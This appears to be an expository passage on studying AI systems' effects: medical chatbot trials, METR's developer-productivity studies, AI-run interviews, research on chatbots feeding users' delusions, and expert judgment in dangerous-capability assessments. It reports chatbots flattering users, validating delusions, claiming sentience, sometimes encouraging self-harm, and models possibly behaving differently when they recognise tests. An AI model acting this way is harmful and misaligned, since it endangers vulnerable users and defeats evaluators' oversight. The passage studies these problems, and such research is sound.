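On average, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third, so more than half of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared on the participant's screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

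Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it included one relevant condition. A model that lists many possibilities is more likely to meet that standard than a participant who lists one or two. This problem does not affect the choice of service, which had only one right answer, and the gap there was smaller. The models alone chose correctly in 56% of cases, compared with at most 44% for any group of people using them.

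The researchers also read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer. The models also made mistakes. One response focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the problem. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

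The trial established that these three models did not noticeably improve people's choice of service in such scenarios, and that people using them named relevant conditions less often than people using their ordinary sources. The conversations suggest, but do not prove, that this happened because users left out information and could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Bean and colleagues could test the first explanation by randomly assigning some participants to a chatbot that asks a fixed list of questions before giving advice. If those participants did better, missing information was part of the problem. The trial also leaves unclear how people who are really ill would behave. The participants earned £2.25 each for working through a written case, and someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully or less clearly.

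Newer models will probably do better alone, but the researchers consider it an open question whether the people using them will too. They also found that two common substitutes for human testing would not have predicted their results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on that scenario.

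The other substitute was a patient simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. The shop tests its refund agent on a simulated customer, so its 82% pass rate could have the same weakness.

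### Software developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) randomized tasks instead of people. The researchers work at METR, the group that had maintainers review AI-written patches. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI tools for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive with AI by dividing the same work into more pieces.

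The researchers measured the effect as the percentage change in time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Over 246 tasks, the developers took an estimated 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this.

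Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. But a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, not the 80 that their later estimate implies. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was around 0.6), but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

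The study tested the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are weak evidence about current tools. It is still a useful example of how researchers can investigate a surprising quantitative result.

The researchers first labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds, and kept the 84 hours that met their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, and reading its output. They were also idle somewhat more often. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%. The AI also saved them some coding and searching, so neither figure measures its net effect on their time.

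The researchers also interviewed the developers and coded the notes inductively. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then solved it without AI. Others complained that the AI lacked undocumented information about the project, such as why a strange-looking line of code had to stay. But a developer using an unfamiliar tool thought that AI had saved him three hours. The timing data are consistent with these accounts, since the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew well.

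In all, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. The five were:

- developers' excessive optimism about AI
- their familiarity with the projects
- the size and complexity of those projects
- the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, of which developers accepted fewer than 44%
- the AI's ignorance of unwritten knowledge

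The trial did not randomize any of these factors, and it could hardly have tested some of them. For example, it included only large, mature projects, so there were no small ones to compare. Overoptimism could explain why developers kept using an optional tool that slowed them down, but not why using it took extra time.

The interviews and the numbers are hard to reconcile on one point. Several developers said that being in a study made them use AI more than was sensible. If this overuse caused the slowdown, developers who used AI as they normally would should have been slowed down less. The paper in one place describes the slowdown as similar for both groups, and in another as greater for the heavy users. The researchers call their whole analysis of causes "speculative, suggestive evidence". The subgroups were small, and some developers were asked pointed questions about the researchers'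 hypotheses, which may have influenced the answers.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference. If developers accepted slower work because it was easier, a trial that measured only time missed something they valued.

### A trial that developers changed by avoiding it

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR called these results unreliable, mainly because of what developers had said in surveys and conversations.

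Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and one participant completed no tasks in the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

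The coin flip was still fair, but developers did not submit many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. As an invented example, suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on two thirds of tasks and 60% on the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the overall saving is about 23%, but a developer who submits only the first kind will show a saving of 5%.

METR therefore regards its estimates as a probable lower bound. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only "very weak evidence" of how much more. The qualitative evidence is more convincing than in the first trial, where it had to explain the effect of AI. Here it only had to show that developers were choosing their tasks with the coin flip in mind, which they could report directly.

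METR has considered shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. It has also tried methods that do not require anyone to work without AI. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person. This method is cheap, but nobody observed the work being done without AI, so the result depends on the model's estimates.

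Surveys depend on respondents' guesses. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because someone might use AI to very quickly build a dashboard that hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

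The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect the public work of only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Seven extreme cases cannot show how much the typical respondent exaggerated, but they are a reason not to take the medians literally.

### A surgical risk score in Singapore

A system can also predict accurately but make little difference to its users. CARES-ML is an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery or spending more than 24 hours in intensive care. Researchers had validated its predictions, and Singapore General Hospital has used it routinely since 2023. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians there who had used it. The research team coded the transcripts inductively, then sorted the codes using an existing framework for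 why health technologies succeed or get abandoned.

The staff thought the algorithm was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. It gave them a general risk estimate without making clear how to act on it, and some of its inputs were opaque to them. They also described a fragmented display, uneven training, and uncertainty about whose job it was to act on the result. They had come to use the score more to follow procedure than to care for patients.

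Measuring the score's predictive accuracy would not have revealed these problems. Several have obvious remedies, such as attaching a recommended action to each level of risk. But the interviews cannot show whether the score improves patients' outcomes. Nor can they show what share of the staff find it unhelpful, because the team deliberately chose people who had used it.

The staff could be wrong about the score's value, just as the developers in METR's trial were wrong about their speed. The hospital could check by asking clinicians to write down their own risk estimates before they see the algorithm's, and later comparing both with patients' outcomes. If the two were equally accurate in routine cases, the score would add little there, as the staff believe. The hospital would need a trial to find out whether showing the score changes treatment or outcomes.

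The complaint about missing guidance also appears outside this hospital. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed 16 Dutch interviews about AI that supports medical decisions, eight with clinicians and eight with AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output, while the experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance metrics.

### Interviews conducted by AI

The Singapore interviews took about six months. A language model can conduct thousands of interviews at once, and Anthropic (2025) has built a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to do this. Researchers give it a goal, and it drafts questions and a plan for the conversation, which they review and edit. It then interviews each participant in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. A researcher analyzes the transcripts with the model, and another AI tool identifies themes and counts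 how many people mentioned each.

Anthropic first tested the interview tool on 1,250 professionals. It then invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and 80,508 people from 159 countries completed an interview within one week in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what this would make possible for them, they talked about things like spending more time with their families. A survey with a single open question might have recorded only the first answer.

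A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than half a percentage point. But the participants were active Claude users who chose to respond, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Anthropic acknowledges that both may have made the answers more positive, and interviewing more people in the same way would not correct for this. Claude also classified the answers, so researchers need to check the percentages against human coding, as they would with any other scanner.

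People may describe their own behavior inaccurately, no matter who asks. In the first test, 65% of the professionals said they mainly used AI to work with them on tasks, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. In Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, the shares were 47% and 49%. This gap does not prove that the professionals misjudged themselves, because the two groups contained different people and users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

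Researchers have to assign interviewers at random to learn whether people answer an AI differently from a human. *AInterviewer* (2026) reports a pilot study that did so, using a text chat for both. The AI's interviews produced significantly more text in total, which the researchers attribute to how quickly it wrote its questions. Answers to human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5), but not statistically significantly so. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result does not show that the two kinds of interview are equally good.

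*Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which human and AI interviewers followed identical instructions. In both studies, participants knew whether they were talking to a person, so any difference in their answers could come from the quality of the questions or from how people feel about talking to a machine. Researchers could separate these two effects by adding a third group in which human interviewers send questions written by the AI.

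Some people seem to speak more freely to an AI than to a person. According to Fast Company Middle East, the researcher Xavier Jaravel found that half of his respondents would choose an AI for their next interview, about 15% would choose a human, and the rest did not mind. Those who preferred the AI felt that it would not judge them. The software professionals in *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) were less enthusiastic. Of 66 respondents, 47% had felt less pressure than with a human researcher, but 38% leaned toward a human interviewer overall and only 20% toward an AI. The topics may explain some of the difference. Jaravel's interviews covered politics and what gives life meaning, and people may fear being judged on these more than on how they organize their programming.

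People who feel comfortable with an AI interviewer may still give inaccurate answers. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on a study which found that AI interviews change how job candidates behave and that the AI cannot tell when they exaggerate. People with nothing to gain can also give misleading answers. In the survey experiment *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a chatbot's follow-up questions led to more detailed answers but made the experience slightly worse for respondents. The chatbot also coded the answers during the conversation, and it got some codes wrong because respondents tended to agree with it.

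Written interviews also lose tone of voice and facial expression. That may matter, since Popp, Keck and colleagues found in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* that talking to participants in person was especially good at revealing things that their ratings of AI-written texts had not. Some AI interviewers can speak. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on them, considers them most suitable when follow-up questions and emotions are not central, and for sensitive subjects such as money and sex.

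The shop could use an AI interviewer to ask several hundred customers why they took store credit. Some might not want to complain to an AI about another AI, so the former clerk should interview a few dozen randomly chosen customers herself to see whether they give the same reasons.

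## Studying harm in real conversations

The shop can ask its customers why they took store credit, and it can randomly assign complaints to its agent or a member of staff. Researchers who suspect that chatbots feed delusions cannot ethically assign people to a chatbot that does so, and someone with a delusion may not know that anything is wrong. They therefore need evidence from several kinds of study. Reports from users and their families show that a harm can occur. Researchers can then read conversations, write a codebook for recognizing the harm, and run a scanner on a known population to estimate how often it occurs. They can use surveys or trials to test whether chatbot use contributes to it.

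### What first reports can show

The media popularized the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people developed delusions while using chatbots heavily. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis, and the cases typically involve delusions without other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. Three themes recur in these delusions: a spiritual awakening or mission, an AI that is conscious or godlike, and an AI that returns the user's romantic feelings.

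*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports submitted to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third rater settled disagreements. The raters found delusions in 102 reports (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. A third of all the reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, 17% mentioned the loss of a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

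These percentages describe the reports and can't show how common harm is among chatbot users. People filled in the form because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the same 185 reports could have come from a population in which such harm affects one user in a thousand or one in a million. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the reports, but that may be because it has more users than its competitors. Most of the reported harm began in the second and third quarters of 2025. One possible explanation is an April 2025 update that OpenAI acknowledged had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The timing could also reflect the general growth in chatbot use, or the form's opening in August 2025, which may have attracted people with recent experiences.

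The source of a report also affects its content. Loss of insight (no longer recognizing that one's beliefs may be false) was 38 percentage points more common in reports by relatives and others than in first-hand ones. People who have lost insight are unlikely to report it themselves, but the gap may also arise because relatives report more severe cases. Even clinicians found the short accounts hard to judge. Their agreement on whether delusions were present was only moderate (Cohen's kappa = 0.52) before the third rater stepped in.

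### Reading 19 chat histories

Reports depend on what people remember and choose to mention. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm. Some came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may appear in both studies. The histories contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and fell in love after it produced love letters. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, while the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

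Five of the researchers began by reading in full the only three conversation histories they had at the time. With a psychiatrist on the team, they combined themes from their reading with others from clinical questionnaires about psychosis. They reduced a list of 53 codes to 28 over three rounds of annotation. The code "grand significance", for instance, covers claims that the user is destined or chosen, but not ordinary encouragement. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context.

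To check the scanner, three people judged 20 messages for each code, and the researchers compared the majority's answer with the scanner's. The results varied widely:

| Code | Share of messages flagged | Flags that people confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
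| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |

The figure for sentience is fairly reliable. If 4 in 13 is typical for grand significance, though, the true share is closer to 12% than to 37.5%. Thirteen messages are too few to correct the figure with confidence, and the three human raters were unsure too, since they never all found grand significance in the same message.

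The shares in the table are averages across participants, so the heaviest user, whose history makes up 31% of all messages, does not dominate the results. Averaging this way matters most for romantic interest, which the scanner flagged in about 22% of all chatbot messages, more than twice the average per participant.

Two researchers read all 81 messages that the scanner had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69. In about 56% of those 69 cases, the chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help. In about 10%, or roughly seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. The 10% figure is less certain, because people confirmed only 3 of the 10 flags for such replies in the validation sample.

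The study has no comparison group because the researchers left out chat histories without signs of delusion. The chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages, but they may do the same with people who are well. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these conversations and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others. They also found that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in the conversation may become romantic.

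### Whether the chatbot leads or follows

A chatbot that endorses a delusion may be strengthening it or merely echoing it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, investigated this using the order of the messages in the same 19 people's histories. If chatbots influence users, a delusional message from the chatbot should help predict later delusional messages from the user, even after accounting for what the user had already said.

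In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with every turn. The model fit the data significantly worse when it left out chatbots' influence on users. Users had a stronger immediate effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users (5.68 against 1.25 on the model's scale), but it faded faster, halving in 0.46 turns compared with 0.81. The chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, so a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion tended to continue doing so.

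Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such timing does not prove causation. When a conversation turns to telepathy, both sides may produce delusional messages for an hour without either persuading the other. The labeling method could also create some of the pattern. The scanner processed each message together with the three before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the scanner more likely to flag the user's next message.

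Researchers can run experiments on models that they could not run on people. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the histories, gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, and used a language model to code the reply. Every model tested showed at least some of the harmful behaviors.

Their results also show how selecting examples of bad behavior can create the appearance of progress. The original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, scored 86% for delusional behavior. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, it scored only 50%. They expected a drop because they had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same reply will often turn out better. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 16%, which is still a large improvement over 50%, the fair baseline.

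### A week of ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common related problems are in ordinary use. It analyzes 1.5 million conversations randomly sampled from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The study looked for three ways an AI might disempower a user: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, making moral judgments in the user's place, or taking over personal decisions and actions.

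The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript shows what people wrote but rarely what they valued or did afterward. If an AI tells someone that a colleague is definitely stalking them, the conversation has the potential to distort the user's view of reality. If the user then writes that they confronted the colleague, the researchers would call the distortion "actualized".

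Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Signs of actualized reality distortion appeared in 0.048%. Another 0.018% showed signs of actualized action distortion, such as people sending messages the AI had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me").

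The "severe" rating covers more than delusions, since it also applies when the AI provides fabricated information. The validation is also too lenient to support a claim about severe cases. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. If the model wrongly rated only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors alone would account for about two thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe.

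Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actualized harm are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret an AI's advice will not return to the conversation to say so. This is plausible, but it assumes that false alarms do not outnumber missed cases.

The average also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all conversations, so if many programmers moved to a different product, the average would rise even if the remaining users' conversations stayed the same.

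User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only when users' actions or value judgments had apparently been distorted, and these users often expressed regret. The share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to a change in the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating.

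The 19 chat histories could not be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use. The Claude study treated each conversation separately, so it is poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over months. A conversation that looks only mildly flattering on its own could be the hundredth of its kind for that user. Among the reports to the Human Line Project that gave a duration, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months.

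### From a rate to a number of people

Even a harm that occurs in only 1 in 10,000 conversations would occur in 10,000 conversations a day on a chatbot that has 100 million daily. Sharma and colleagues make the same calculation for a hypothetical chatbot of that size and estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for reality distortion. They cannot say how many people this would involve. Ten thousand conversations could come from 10,000 people who had one each, or from 500 people who had 20 each.

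Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, quotes two estimates of the same situation from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. The share of users is seven times as large because a single such message is enough to count a user, and most of that user's other messages may be unremarkable.

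The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people. About 1.2 million people (0.15%) showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence. The three numbers can't be added together because the groups may overlap.

None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Among 800 million people, some would be having a psychotic episode in any given week even without using a chatbot. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers need to compare people who differ in their chatbot use but are otherwise alike.

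### Usage data, a survey and a trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines three sources of evidence about emotional use of ChatGPT. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, built 25 scanners for cues such as loneliness, affection and pet names, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations. They also surveyed users through a pop-up on the website and ran a trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full.

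| Source | Sample | What it added | What it could not show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanners | Over 3 million conversations | A small group of users accounts for much of the emotional use | How those users felt, or why |
| Survey | 4,076 responses | Some users, a minority, think of ChatGPT as a friend | The views of people who ignored the pop-up |
| Trial | 981 people over 28 days | Effects of voice and of conversation topic | Effects of time spent, or of having a chatbot at all |

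The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among some 6,000 of them, most rarely or never triggered a typical scanner, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers had both survey answers and scanner results for about 400 users, which let them check the scanners against the survey. Users who called ChatGPT a friend did have more conversations with emotional cues.

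In the trial, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive or otherwise problematic use.

Combining the methods was most useful for studying voice. In a preliminary sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, most scanners flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. When Phang and colleagues assigned participants to voice or text in a trial, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional. They conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. The researchers needed the usage data to find the difference in ordinary use and the trial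 to distinguish between the two explanations.

With time spent held constant, participants who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale. But voice also affected how long people talked (4.4 minutes a day with text, 6.2 with the engaging voice), and those who talked longer ended up lonelier. Holding time constant may therefore hide some of the harm from voice. Comparing the randomized groups without adjusting for time would give a better estimate of its overall effect.

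The most worrying result is that heavy use goes with more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with other people. This comparison was not randomized, because participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but not for later events such as a breakup in the second week, which might have led someone both to feel lonely and to talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every group had a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited completed the study. If those who found it upsetting were more likely to drop out, the results look too favorable.

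A future trial could limit daily use for some randomly chosen volunteers and compare them with the rest. That would test the effect of time spent directly, and reducing a possible risk is easier to justify ethically than creating one. It would still reveal little about delusions, because if 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, researchers should expect fewer than one such person among 981 participants.

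### Who may read the conversations

People who donate their chat histories can consent to having researchers read them in full, but few do so, and the histories may identify them even without their names. Before Moore and colleagues released excerpts for *DelusionEval*, they used software to replace names and other identifiers, and eight researchers then looked for any it had missed. They could do this reliably only for excerpts of up to about 20 messages, so they released only those. Yet models seem to do worst in long conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, rising to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Because the longer excerpts are private, other researchers cannot check some of the most important results against the original data.

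Companies, by contrast, hold millions of conversations, but to protect users they often let only software analyze them. In the ChatGPT study, nobody read the conversations from the platform. Sharma and colleagues relied on a language model's summaries of groups of similar conversations, and noticed during development that these summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts. A company also chooses which questions to study and has an interest in the answers. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

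In a more limited arrangement, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without seeing any of them. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the groups received only categories and percentages. They are allowed to publish results that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study.

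Nobody could read the conversations, so poorly worded questions were hard to detect. The groups had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. The arrangement gives outsiders some independence, but it leaves out the close reading that would show whether the conversations in a category fit its name.

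Privacy can also conflict with helping people. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis responders could review conversations flagged by a scanner and step in. But even among their 19 participants, only 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts contained any. Such thoughts are presumably rarer among ordinary users, so a much larger share of the flags would probably be false, and strangers would read the private conversations of many people who were in no danger.

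A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to read their conversations over several months and interview them afterward. Many would refuse, and people in distress might refuse more often. But the company could run the same scanner on the conversations of everyone it asked, without anyone reading the refusers' messages, and report only the totals. If the scanner flagged far more conversations among those who refused, researchers would know that the volunteers' conversations understated the harm.

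## Expert judgment in decisions about dangerous capabilities

Researchers can study chatbot delusions through cases that have already happened, but a company has to judge before release whether a model could take over its own AI research or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have mostly relied on capability tests, which work well as long as models fail them, because a model that can't fix a small program can't run a research project either.

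Passing a test is harder to interpret than failing one. Suppose a research project takes ten skills and a developer has tests for six of them. A model that fails any of the six can't do the project alone, but one that passes them all may still lack some of the other four skills. Evaluators call a test saturated once models pass most of it, and a saturated test can no longer show that a new model lacks the dangerous capability.

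METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish the bound. Measurements of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already been imprecise. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives that version's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, as at least 16 hours. The confidence interval runs from 8.5 hours, about one working day, to 55 hours, more than a working week. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) were also becoming harder to measure.

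Harder tests would help, but they take time to build, and the next model may pass those too. In the meantime, evaluators use other evidence. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 focus on the wrong measures of success and the wrong pieces of information. It also saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Three months later, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from what it knew about earlier models and trends and from information provided by Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

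In an assessment of dangerous capabilities, scores show the least a model can do and whether it fits the trend set by earlier models. The mistakes that evaluators observe are a reason to think it can't do much more, but someone has to judge whether those mistakes would ruin a real project or only slow it down.

Developers then combine the evidence in a written argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, which is model behavior that developers did not intend. One is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each supporting claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

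Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of misalignment, and each of the four reasons cuts those odds to a third. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four reasons depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave normally when they notice a test, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The odds would then be close to 1 to 3, a probability of about 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

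### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, a capability that might speed up AI progress dangerously. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). The most reassuring answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

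Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, disclosed the five answers. Anthropic had contacted these employees and wrote that they had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 below 50% and one unknown. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was "very low".

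The answer options alone make that conclusion hard to support. An employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 0.1% chance, and all 16 would have ticked it even if each had thought the chance was 40%. Anthropic did not put a number on "very low", but METR suggests that an option like "<1%" would be closer to it, or that respondents could write in a percentage.

"Drop-in replacement" was also open to interpretation, since some of the five apparently answered a different question from the one Anthropic meant to ask. A pilot, like those researchers use to test a codebook, might have exposed the problem in time. The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They could see from its title and first line that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect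 to see".

The follow-up is a more serious problem than the "minor issue" METR rated it. Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, nobody found out, so the correction could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But even a friendly question can change an answer, and the result would still be biased even if all five had changed their minds for good reasons.

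The survey also had only sixteen respondents. If they had been a random sample, the five initial dissenters would mean that between 11% and 59% of the staff held such a view. A larger survey would narrow this range but would not show whether the view is right, since colleagues who use the same model and talk to each other can all make the same mistake. The respondents also worked for the company releasing the model, which gave them an interest in the answer, although pride in their work could just as easily have led them to overrate the model.

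METR doubted that the respondents could judge such things accurately even if they tried, because the developers in its own trial had believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. It was especially skeptical of the respondents' predictions about what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

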